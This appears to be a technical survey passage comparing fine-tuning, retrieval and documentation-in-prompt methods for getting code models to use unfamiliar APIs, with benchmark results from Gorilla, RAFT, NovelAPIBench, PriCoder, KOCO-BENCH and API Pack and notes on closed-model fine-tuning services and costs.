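| Request | Detect moving animals for a zoo, using TensorFlow Hub | Recognise cars and pedestrians in a street scene, using Torch Hub |
| Documentation in the prompt | None | The entry for HybridNets: its purpose, test results, example code and the call that loads it |
| Answer to learn | `hub.load` with the address of the detector `ssd_mobilenet_v2` | `torch.hub.load('datvuthanh/hybridnets', 'hybridnets', pretrained=True)` |

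The first prompt does not contain the name `ssd_mobilenet_v2`, so the model can lower its loss only by storing the name in its weights. The second prompt contains the whole call, so the model can find and copy it instead.

The second format, which puts the documentation entry in the prompt, teaches the model few API names. The model can use the entry to give the API's name a high probability even before fine-tuning, and training has little effect on tokens that the model already expects.

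### Gorilla

Patil and colleagues collected about 1,650 model descriptions from Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and HuggingFace for their benchmark, APIBench. They converted each into an entry with fixed fields, such as the model's purpose, the call that loads it, the call's arguments and the model's measured performance. An "API" in this benchmark is a call that loads one particular model, so many entries use the same function and differ only in the arguments.

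The researchers wrote 18 pairs of requests and calls by hand, six for each collection. For each entry, they gave GPT-4 the documentation and three of these pairs, and asked it to write ten realistic requests that neither named nor hinted at the API.

They then fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. They trained one on the requests alone. For the other, they ended every prompt with an instruction to use the correct entry for reference, followed by the entry itself. Patil and colleagues call this second method retriever-aware training.

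A program scores each answer by comparing the answer's syntax tree with the entries, without running the code. To be correct, an answer must call the right function with the arguments that identify the model. The table shows the share of correct answers for both versions. BM25 and GPT-Index (a search that uses an OpenAI model) each supplied one entry per request.

| Documentation at test time | Torch Hub, trained without entries | Torch Hub, trained with entries | HuggingFace, trained without entries | HuggingFace, trained with entries | TensorFlow Hub, trained without entries | TensorFlow Hub, trained with entries |
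|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Found by BM25 | 37.6% | 40.3% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| Found by GPT-Index | 60.2% | 61.8% | 28.1% | 47.5% | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| Correct entry | 54.8% | 67.2% | 45.6% | 91.3% | 82.9% | 94.2% |

The model trained with documentation entries got nothing right without them, and almost every call it wrote was invented. Yuan and colleagues later found the same with renamed NumPy functions.

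The model trained without documentation entries did well from memory, but this doesn't show that it could handle unfamiliar APIs. Patil and colleagues split the data by pairs of requests and APIs, so a test request could require an API that had appeared in training with other requests. Adding the correct entry to the model's prompt slightly lowered its accuracy on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. For HuggingFace, the preprint's text reports a gain of about one point, but its table shows a drop of 26 points.

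Imperfect search lowered the accuracy of both versions. With BM25, most of the retriever-aware model's errors were calls to real but unsuitable models. This model may have learned to copy whatever entry it received, because the entry was always correct in training.

Without such training, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the retriever-aware model when given the correct entry, scoring 66.3% on Torch Hub and 95.0% on TensorFlow Hub. GPT-4 scored about the same on Torch Hub (66.1%) but only 55.9% on TensorFlow Hub, where Claude scored 74.7%. The original LLaMA-7B scored 16.1% on Torch Hub and 12.6% on TensorFlow Hub. Retriever-aware training raised LLaMA-7B to about the same accuracy as GPT-3.5 on both collections, and well above GPT-4 and Claude on TensorFlow Hub.

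Patil and colleagues also changed the documentation at test time. For a request to remove the background from an image, the original entry described a model named `fcn_resnet50` in the repository `pytorch/vision`. When they changed the model in the entry to `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla called the new model, and when they changed the repository, it used the new one. They present only these examples and give no accuracy figure for changed entries. Both changes replace one name with another, which Gorilla can copy, so a new required argument would be a harder test.

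### RAFT and distracting documents

Gorilla's training prompts never contained a wrong entry, whereas real search results often do. RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), a 2024 method whose developers included Patil, adds irrelevant documents to the training prompts. Liu and colleagues used the following version in NovelAPIBench:

```text
for each training task:
    documents = the entries for two other training APIs
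    with probability 0.8: add the entry for the API the task needs
    shuffle the documents and put them in the prompt
    train the model on the task's correct solution
```

The model can't rely on an entry's position, so it has to compare the entries with the task. In about a fifth of the prompts, neither entry describes the right API. Copying from either would give a wrong answer, so these prompts discourage the model from relying on every search result.

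### Testing on APIs absent from training

Liu and colleagues split their tasks by API to separate skill in using documentation from memory of particular APIs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,502 tasks covering 722 APIs and tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 other APIs. Besides RAFT, they tried ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same solutions but no documentation. For both methods, they trained low-rank adapters in every layer for three passes over the data.

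They also applied three knowledge-editing methods to the same training tasks:

- GRACE, described in the previous section, stores corrections in a separate table.
- MEMIT calculates changes to several layers that store many new answers at once.
- AlphaEdit-LoRA, the researchers' own variant of a method called AlphaEdit, trains adapters in five layers. It confines the changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, to protect what the model already knows.

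Every model then attempted the test tasks without documentation and again with all four components of the target API's entry. The table shows pass@1. The last column compares each model with the original when both had the documentation, and gives a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Method | No documentation | Target documentation | Change from original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 71.3% | – |
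| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% | +11.5 (6.8 to 16.4) |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% | +14.1 (8.9 to 19.2) |
| GRACE | 0.3% | 70.1% | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.3) |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% | +0.9 (−2.6 to 4.4) |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA | 1.1% | 75.6% | +4.3 (−0.6 to 9.4) |

Without documentation, the best of these models solved eight of the 348 tasks. With documentation, ordinary fine-tuning solved 40 more tasks than the original model, and RAFT solved 49 more. The intervals for all three editing methods include zero, so these methods may have had no effect. Liu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

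RAFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by nine tasks, a difference that may be due to chance. RAFT also had little opportunity to show its advantage, because the test prompts contained only the correct entry. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained models with real search results.

Fine-tuning made the model more likely to use the API in the documentation. The original model wrote its own version of the function in 24 tasks, while the two fine-tuned models each did so in one. For example, one task was to remove the login fields from a request and report any that were missing. The original model removed the fields one at a time in a loop. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called `get_and_pop_keys`, the documented function from the DeepChem library, and converted its error into the type the task required.

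Some of the gain therefore comes from following the benchmark's rule that a solution must call the target API. A user might have accepted the loop if it worked. But fine-tuning also corrected mistakes in the surrounding code. The original model had 37 such failures. Ordinary fine-tuning fixed 16 of them, and RAFT fixed 24. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also failed 17 tasks that it had originally passed, and after RAFT it failed 20.

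The poor results without documentation agree with the transfer test in the previous section, in which training for ndonnx didn't help with numba-cuda, or vice versa. Zhang and colleagues ran that test without documentation, so it couldn't have shown whether training made the model better at using documentation. NovelAPIBench's split is also less strict, because the training set could include other functions from the same library. Even so, training on those functions did little to help the model recall the ones it hadn't seen.

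### Training on the target API itself

Liu and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on the same API it must later use. They took 296 APIs, each with an easy, a medium and a hard task, then trained a model on two of each API's tasks and tested it on the third. They trained a second model on the same number of tasks for other APIs, matched by library.

With the original training settings, both models solved less than 2% of the test tasks without documentation. Liu and colleagues then trained for ten passes over the data at five times the learning rate. The other model solved 1.9% of the test tasks, while the model trained on the target APIs solved 19.5%. The model trained on the target APIs also solved 97.4% of its training tasks, so it had mostly memorised the solutions without learning to adapt them.

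Two examples per API are probably too few. PriCoder's training set for ndonnx had about 112 examples per API, which may be one reason its models used that library much better from memory.

With documentation in the prompt, training on the target API mattered much less. The model trained on the target APIs scored 74.6% and the one trained on other APIs scored 73.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The original model scored 65.6% with the same documentation. For a library that changes often, these results favour training on a broad set of APIs and supplying the current documentation when the model answers.

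### Adding documentation to PriCoder's models

PriCoder trains a model on one library, but a developer can still put that library's documentation in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the target documentation and with the three search methods described earlier. The table shows the fine-tuned models' pass@1.

| In the prompt | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NdonnxEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NumbaEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NdonnxEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NumbaEval | LLaMA3.1-8B, NdonnxEval | LLaMA3.1-8B, NumbaEval |
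|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 48.2% | 24.1% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Plain search | 46.8% | 19.3% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 22.8% | 25.1% |
| EpiGen | 44.8% | 24.5% | 47.6% | 35.1% | 27.5% | 24.0% |
| CAPIR | 47.1% | 24.3% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Target documentation | 55.4% | 28.7% | 56.4% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 27.8% |

Adding target documentation raised pass@1 in all six cases, by 2.6 to 8.4 points. Combining fine-tuning with target documentation also beat target documentation alone every time. Adding documentation failed to improve only two measures, both of whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs ran on NumbaEval. On one of them, the estimated chance that at least one of five programs would run fell from 83.6% to 82.4%.

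Search results lowered pass@1 in 13 of 18 cases, by as much as 9.5 points, and never raised it by more than 2 points. Developers using similar models should therefore measure the search's recall before adding its results to every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. First, the searches missed most of the required APIs and returned irrelevant entries that could lead the model to the wrong API. Second, PriCoder's training prompts contain no documentation, so its models get no practice in judging which retrieved entries are relevant.

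Neither poor retrieval nor the mismatch between training without documentation and testing with it explains the results by itself. With the plain search, LLaMA3.1-8B lost 9.5 points on NdonnxEval, where recall was 23%, but gained slightly on NumbaEval, where recall was 4%. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the target documentation, it helped despite the mismatch. Liu and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning also included no documentation, but the model used documentation better afterwards.

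Gorilla's results roughly show how much each cause can matter. Training with entries, which removes the mismatch, raised accuracy with imperfect search by 2 to 19 points across the three collections. Replacing the search results with the correct entry then added 5 to 74 points. Bad search results were the larger problem there, although Gorilla's tasks need only one call and its training prompts contained no irrelevant entries.

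A natural next experiment would be to add both relevant and irrelevant documentation entries to PriCoder's training prompts, as RAFT does. Some prompts should probably have no documentation, since Gorilla's retriever-aware version learned nothing it could use without an entry. Zhang and colleagues leave improving retrieval and reducing the mismatch to future work.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval for a workflow language

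Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) compared the two methods directly at Microsoft in *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, using a small language for describing office automations. A typical program posts a message in Teams whenever someone submits a form. The language represents each web API as a function, and the study covered about 700 of them, with up to five calls per program.

The researchers took 67,000 programs based on users' automations and had GPT-4 write a matching request for each. They used these pairs to fine-tune Codex, an OpenAI code model, with low-rank adapters. For the retrieval system, they gave GPT-4 the 20 most relevant pairs and the definitions of the functions those pairs used. They trained the encoder for this search to place two requests close together when their programs call similar functions.

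They measured similarity to the correct program by the order of its calls:

similarity = length of the longest shared sequence of calls / number of calls in the longer program

In one example, the generated program makes the same two calls as the correct one but adds an unnecessary profile lookup between them, so the similarity is 2/3. The measure ignores arguments, and the researchers didn't run the programs.

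On 1,000 test requests, the two systems had the same average similarity. The share of programs with invalid syntax was 5.3 percentage points lower for the retrieval system, but the share with invented function names was 1.7 points higher and the share with invented parameters was 1.1 points higher. Bassamzadeh and Methani published only these differences, not the underlying scores.

The share of programs with invented parameters rose to 6.8 percentage points above the fine-tuned model's when the researchers searched for function definitions that resembled the request, instead of using those that belonged to the 20 examples. They suggest that too many API descriptions can confuse the model.

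This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because GPT-4 was generally a stronger model than Codex. The retrieval system also depended on the same 67,000 pairs as fine-tuning, so it didn't remove the need for examples. Bassamzadeh and Methani argue that retrieval has an advantage for new APIs because it needs no retraining, but they left testing this to later work.

### Whole frameworks

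To learn a framework, a developer needs to understand its data formats, its rules and how its parts fit together, as well as its individual calls. KOCO-BENCH (Jiang et al., 2026), which the previous section used as evidence on fine-tuning, tests whether models can acquire this knowledge. It covers 11 frameworks in six fields, including reinforcement learning, robotics and software for Huawei's Ascend processors.

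For each framework, the benchmark supplies documentation, source code and usage examples, which a developer can use for training, retrieval or both. This material averages 77,000 lines per framework and reaches 400,500 for the largest. The coding tasks come from separate projects built on the frameworks. The model has to write 131 core functions, which average 52 lines and have about nine unit tests each. For frameworks without suitable projects, multiple-choice questions test the model's knowledge instead.

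Without the supplied material, six leading models from 2025 did badly on the coding tasks. Kimi-K2 had the highest average pass@1 at 8.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 6.1%. None of the six solved any task for the retrieval frameworks. Newer models would probably score higher.

Fine-tuning and retrieval helped only slightly, and neither helped consistently across fields. The training methods also became less effective as the amount of material grew. The most common errors were misused APIs and violations of the framework's rules about data.

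These results are much worse than NovelAPIBench's, but the tests differ. NovelAPIBench gives the model a short entry for one API and trains it on solved tasks. KOCO-BENCH requires the model to find and combine knowledge spread across a large body of text and code, much of which doesn't show how to complete a task.

Coding agents did better than either method, and the best, Claude Code, reached 34.2%. An agent can open files as it needs them, follow a function to its definition and run tests, so it doesn't depend on one search before it starts writing. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working this way, because Claude Code also runs on a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter one that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned.

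## What can be done for closed models, and where it stops

Jiang and colleagues could fine-tune a small Qwen model on KOCO-BENCH's frameworks, but not the model behind Claude Code, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Most other remedies don't need the weights. A developer can put specifications and usage examples in a closed model's prompt, give it a search tool, run its code and return the errors, and save information from earlier runs for later prompts. These additions can also lower accuracy, as happened on CloudAPIBench when GPT-4o searched before every call.

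| | Open model, run locally | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, examples, search and error messages | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | Any method | Only the methods and models the provider sells |
| Token probabilities | Always available | Only if the provider returns them |
| Blocking invalid tokens as the model writes | Any rule | Only the rules the provider supports |
| Staying on one version | Indefinitely | Until the provider shuts it down |
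| Keeping private code in the organisation | Yes | Not with an ordinary hosted service |

### Fine-tuning that providers sell

Some providers fine-tune closed models on training examples that customers upload. The provider hosts the tuned model, and the customer can send it requests but can't download it.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

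A fine-tuned model works only until the underlying model is shut down. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions for 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the fine-tuning service closes will have little more than a week to use the result. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) that it was extending fine-tuning of those two models for current customers.

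Google still offers fine-tuning for a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The customer supplies the reward function, which can match text, use a Gemini model as judge, run Python code in an isolated environment at Google, or call the customer's own web service. The last option looks the most useful for a private library, because the service could have the library installed and run each generated program against tests.

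Google Cloud recommends trying prompting first, and fine-tuning only if that isn't enough. It suggests hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning, but only dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement learning. Customers can also do supervised fine-tuning first and continue with reinforcement learning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B needed that order to learn renamed NumPy functions, but a much larger closed model might not. Google lists code generation as a suitable use of reinforcement learning but gives no accuracy figures for it.

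The options for Claude have been narrower. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several open Llama models and only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. When AWS launched fine-tuning for that model, its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model reached end of life on 10 September 2026 in most regions, including the one where customers could fine-tune it, and the remaining regions were due to follow by 27 November. Unless AWS has added another Claude model since July, its customers can no longer fine-tune Claude.

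### What the provider controls

A developer who builds on a tuned closed model has to plan for its retirement. One developer with a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum (*Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*) whether the tuned model would stop working when the base model shut down in October 2026. On Bedrock, AWS restricts customisation once a model enters its "Legacy" stage, and requests fail after the end-of-life date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. The developer can reuse the training examples and tests to tune a successor, but not the trained adapter, which works only with the weights it was trained with.

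Providers also retire models that haven't been fine-tuned. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. A replacement may have been trained on more recent library versions, but it may also respond differently to prompts the developer adjusted for the old model.

Some techniques need access to the model's internal calculations. Jain and colleagues used the probability of each token in an API's name to decide when to search the documentation. They could do this with GPT-4o, but if a provider doesn't return probabilities, only their check for invented names still works. A developer could instead request several answers and search when they call different APIs, though this takes extra requests.

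Constrained decoding is harder to replace. Maninger and colleagues' filter has to run before the model selects each token, and only the provider of a closed model can set that up. Providers offer a limited version that makes the output fit a given structure, but Google Cloud warned in December 2025 that this feature could lower the quality of tuned Gemini models because the constraint isn't applied during training.

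Private code poses a more basic problem, because every prompt to an ordinary hosted model leaves the organisation. Retrieval sends a few documentation entries at a time, while hosted fine-tuning sends a training set that may cover the whole library. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gave this risk as a reason to improve open models, citing news reports that Samsung had banned staff from using AI tools after a leak and that JPMorgan had restricted ChatGPT. An organisation whose rules forbid sending its code outside has to use a model it can run itself, even if a closed one is more accurate.

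### Open models and GPT-4 in 2023

Xu and colleagues asked how close open models could come to GPT-4 at calling software tools. They built a benchmark of eight tools, including a weather service, a home-search site and Google Sheets, and ran the generated calls to check the outcome. They applied three remedies to the open models:

- **Generated training data.** A developer wrote templates that paired a request with the right call. For a robot, one could pair "move to (x, y)" with `robot.move_to(x, y)`. A program filled in random values to produce many examples, and the researchers trained one model on the examples for all the tools.
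- **Retrieved demonstrations.** For each request, a search program added the three most similar worked examples to the prompt. Most tools had between 10 and 83 examples to choose from.
- **A system prompt.** Fixed instructions told the model to write only executable code, without explanations around it.

Writing the templates and demonstrations took a developer about a day per tool. GPT-4 got the same system prompt and demonstration search but no training, because OpenAI did not offer training for GPT-4 at the time. The table shows success rates on five of the tools. "Before" means the model had only the API documentation.

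| Tool | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | LLaMA-30B, before | LLaMA-30B, after | StarCoder, before | StarCoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 81.3% | 99.0% | 39.0% | 100.0% | 32.0% | 99.0% |
| Cat pictures | 97.4% | 98.0% | 49.0% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 97.0% |
| Home search | 76.6% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 7.0% | 83.0% |
| Trip booking | 91.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 85.8% | 13.3% | 80.8% |
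| Google Sheets | 5.7% | 68.6% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 21.2% |

For home search, the remedies cut LLaMA-30B's gap to GPT-4 from 77 points to 11. For Google Sheets, the gap grew from 6 points to 66, because GPT-4 gained far more from the demonstrations and system prompt than LLaMA-30B did from all three remedies. One Google Sheets task was to change the price of beef in a small table, which takes a simple call but requires the model to work out that the price is in cell C2.

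Xu and colleagues concluded that the open models were competitive with GPT-4 on four of the eight tools. On one of those four, an online shop, GPT-4 scored zero and the best open model scored 3.5, so the models were level mainly because they all failed.

Of the three remedies, training helped the open models most. When the researchers removed one remedy at a time, results fell on five to seven tasks without training, three to five without demonstrations, and at most three without the system prompt. GPT-4 may have needed training less because it already knew some of the services. It could pick the right weather API without documentation, which the open models struggled to do. Its lead on these public services is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a private library.

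### API Pack

Guo, Meza Soria and colleagues (2024), in *API Pack*, tested whether training on many web APIs helps a model call ones it has never seen. They assembled 1.1 million pairs of instructions and calls from the published specifications of 11,213 APIs:

1. They extracted each endpoint's name, purpose, method and path, and dropped endpoints with missing information.
2. A conversion program turned each specification into working request code in up to ten programming languages. One of the four sources already included such code.
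3. They filled templates with the details of three endpoints per API to make sample instructions. People corrected the samples for two sources, and Mistral-7B, an open model, did so for the other two.
4. Mistral-7B used the samples as a guide to write five candidate instructions for each call.
5. A program checked each call's format, and Mistral-7B labelled each instruction as good or bad. The researchers kept a pair only if it had at least two good instructions.

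To choose among the good instructions, they measured how well Mistral-7B could reconstruct the endpoint's details from each one:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the original details. If there were only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 under one instruction, that instruction would score −0.46. A vaguer instruction, under which they had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, would score −1.61 and rank lower. This step needs the probability of text that the developer supplies, not just of text the model writes, so it is easiest with an open model.

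The calls came from specifications, not from a language model, so they are less likely to contain invented names than PriCoder's unfiltered examples. The method suits single web requests, but it can't produce programs that combine several calls.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B on 20,000 of the Python pairs. In one version, each training prompt also included three examples from the same API. They compared the fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on APIs that were not in the training data. The right-hand column shows the results when every model, including the two closed ones, had three retrieved examples in its prompt.

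| Model | No examples | Three retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, original | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained without examples in the prompt | 8.5% | 44.1% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained with examples in the prompt | 8.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 44.3% |

The best fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 by 5.2 points. The version trained without examples only matched GPT-4, so the lead came from training the model to use examples. The models depended on examples at test time for nearly all their accuracy, whether or not they had been fine-tuned.

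The scoring probably favoured the fine-tuned models. Guo and colleagues did not run the calls. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.9, using

r = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number in both texts. For two calls of 200 characters each, up to 20 characters could differ. Writing `name` instead of `summary` in the Google Calendar call would usually pass, although the request would be wrong. A correct request in a different layout could fail. Training on 20,000 calls from the same conversion program teaches a model that program's layout, whereas GPT-4 had only three examples to learn it from.

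Gorilla's lead over GPT-4 on TensorFlow Hub dates from the same period and was also measured by comparing the generated code with reference entries, without running it. Guo and colleagues' comparison is hard to repeat because it used two closed model versions from November 2023, both of which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown by October 2026.

### Closed models on changing libraries

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tests one closed model, GPT-4o mini, with different amounts of information about the same updates. The table gives the share of all the model's answers that both used the update and ran, calculated from the published counts.

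| Type of update | Short note on the change | Note and documentation | The same, with reasoning and a self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for an old function (45) | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Changed function (128) | 73% | 68% | 75% |
| New function (97) | 35% | 70% | 81% |
| All (270) | 57% | 72% | 80% |

Documentation doubled the model's success with new functions. For changed functions, seven fewer programs ran with the documentation than with the note alone, though this difference may be due to chance. A short note may often be enough for changed functions, since the model already knows the rest of the call. GPT-4o mini is an older model that OpenAI is now retiring.

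GPT-5 gained less than the open models from Majdoub and colleagues' loop of documentation, checking and correction, which removed 64 library errors from its code:

| Error in GPT-5's code | Plain request | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Invented library or component | 28 | 11 |
| Outdated library or component | 49 | 31 |
| Wrong import path | 35 | 31 |
| Missing import | 29 | 22 |
| Unused import | 27 | 9 |

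Eighteen of the 64 were unused imports, which clutter a program but rarely break it. Current documentation should correct wrong import paths most directly, yet these errors hardly declined. The same loop did cut Mistral's from 89 to 38. The researchers removed the documentation separately only for DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-5's results don't show how much of its gain came from documentation and how much from checking.

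Coding agents can now open documentation as they need it. OpenAI publishes its documentation as plain-text pages with an index file called `llms.txt`, so an agent can read the index and fetch only the relevant pages. Its coding agent, Codex, also has a documentation skill that developers can use when they move a project to a newer OpenAI model. A company could arrange a private library's documentation in the same way.

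Results for such agents are promising but hard to interpret. Claude Code's lead on KOCO-BENCH may come partly from reading source code and running tests, and Agent-Diff averages the gain from documentation across open and closed models. A clearer test would run the same agent with the same private library and tools, and provide the documentation in only half of the runs.

### Do small fine-tuned models still have an advantage?

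The 2023 and 2024 comparisons don't settle this for current closed models, which are much stronger than GPT-4 was. Later studies of unfamiliar libraries mostly compare open models with one another. Zhang and colleagues gave the target documentation only to open models, and Liu and colleagues used six models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5-mini attempted the NovelAPIBench tasks with documentation, but its attempts were used only to filter the tasks, so its success on the remaining ones isn't a fair score.

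Li and colleagues tested GLM-4-Plus, a 2024 model that its developer offers only as a service, on the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues had used for their fine-tuned models, so the results can be roughly compared. On NdonnxEval, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 48.0% without documentation. GLM-4-Plus scored 33.1% with documentation from CAPIR's search, 56.2% with the target documentation, and 69.2% with CAPIR's search and a memory of earlier runs. The closed model therefore beat the small fine-tuned one only when it had better information than CAPIR's search alone provided.

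On NumbaEval, GLM-4-Plus scored 52.4% even without help, compared with 35.6% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. The two studies may differ in prompts and settings. With a plain search on NdonnxEval, the untuned Qwen model scored 28.4% in one study and 25.2% in the other, so gaps of a few points between the studies mean little. The memory also learned from the benchmark's own tests, which a developer might not have.

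On this evidence, fine-tuning a small model can still be worthwhile if the library is very unfamiliar and the search is unreliable, but it doesn't give small models a general advantage over closed ones. It is an open question how a leading closed model from late 2026 would compare with a fine-tuned small model on a truly private library. The gains that small open models get from documentation aren't enough to answer it, because a stronger model may need the documentation less or use it better.

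### Longer prompts or one-off training

Including documentation in the prompt adds to the cost of every request, while most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start. Google Cloud lists cheaper requests, due to shorter prompts, among the benefits of fine-tuning. But it charges 1.5 times the base model's price for requests to tuned versions of Gemini 3 and later models, which can cancel the saving.

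Suppose a request has b tokens, the documentation adds d, and the answer has a tokens that each cost w times as much as an input token. Measured in input tokens, the costs per request are

with documentation: b + d + w × a

with a tuned model and no documentation: 1.5 × (b + w × a)

The tuned model is cheaper per request only if d exceeds half of (b + w × a). For a request and an answer of 500 tokens each, with w = 5, the threshold is 1,500 tokens. Chen and colleagues' documentation entries averaged 140 to 309 tokens, so a typical search result of ten entries would total 1,400 to 3,090 tokens. It could therefore cost slightly less than the surcharge or about twice as much.

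With 3,000 tokens of documentation and an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, a request would cost $0.0060 with documentation and $0.0045 with the tuned model. The tuned model would save $0.0015 per request, so recovering $300 of preparation and training costs would take 200,000 requests. The $300 is within the range estimated earlier for PriCoder's ndonnx process, though a provider's charges would differ. A team that sends 1,000 requests a day would need more than six months to recover it, and a new release of the library could require retraining before then.

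Caching can further reduce the cost of long prompts. Some services store the beginning of a prompt and charge a separate rate when a later request reuses it, as AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes for repeated conversation text. If reused text cost a tenth of the normal price, 3,000 tokens of documentation would cost as much as 300, and the tuned model in this example would never become cheaper. Caching works best when every request includes the same documentation, such as the complete reference for a small library. It helps less with search results, because they change from one request to the next.

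Corrections also add to the cost, because each round involves more calls to the model. In Majdoub and colleagues' system, GPT-5 needed a median of 1.7 rounds of correction and Llama 3 needed 2.5. Training could save money if it reduced the number of rounds, but they tested the system only with untuned models.

These calculations also assume that the tuned model no longer needs documentation. After training, PriCoder's models still gained 2.6 to 8.4 points when given the target documentation. A developer who wants that extra accuracy from a tuned Gemini model would pay for the training, the surcharge and the longer prompts.
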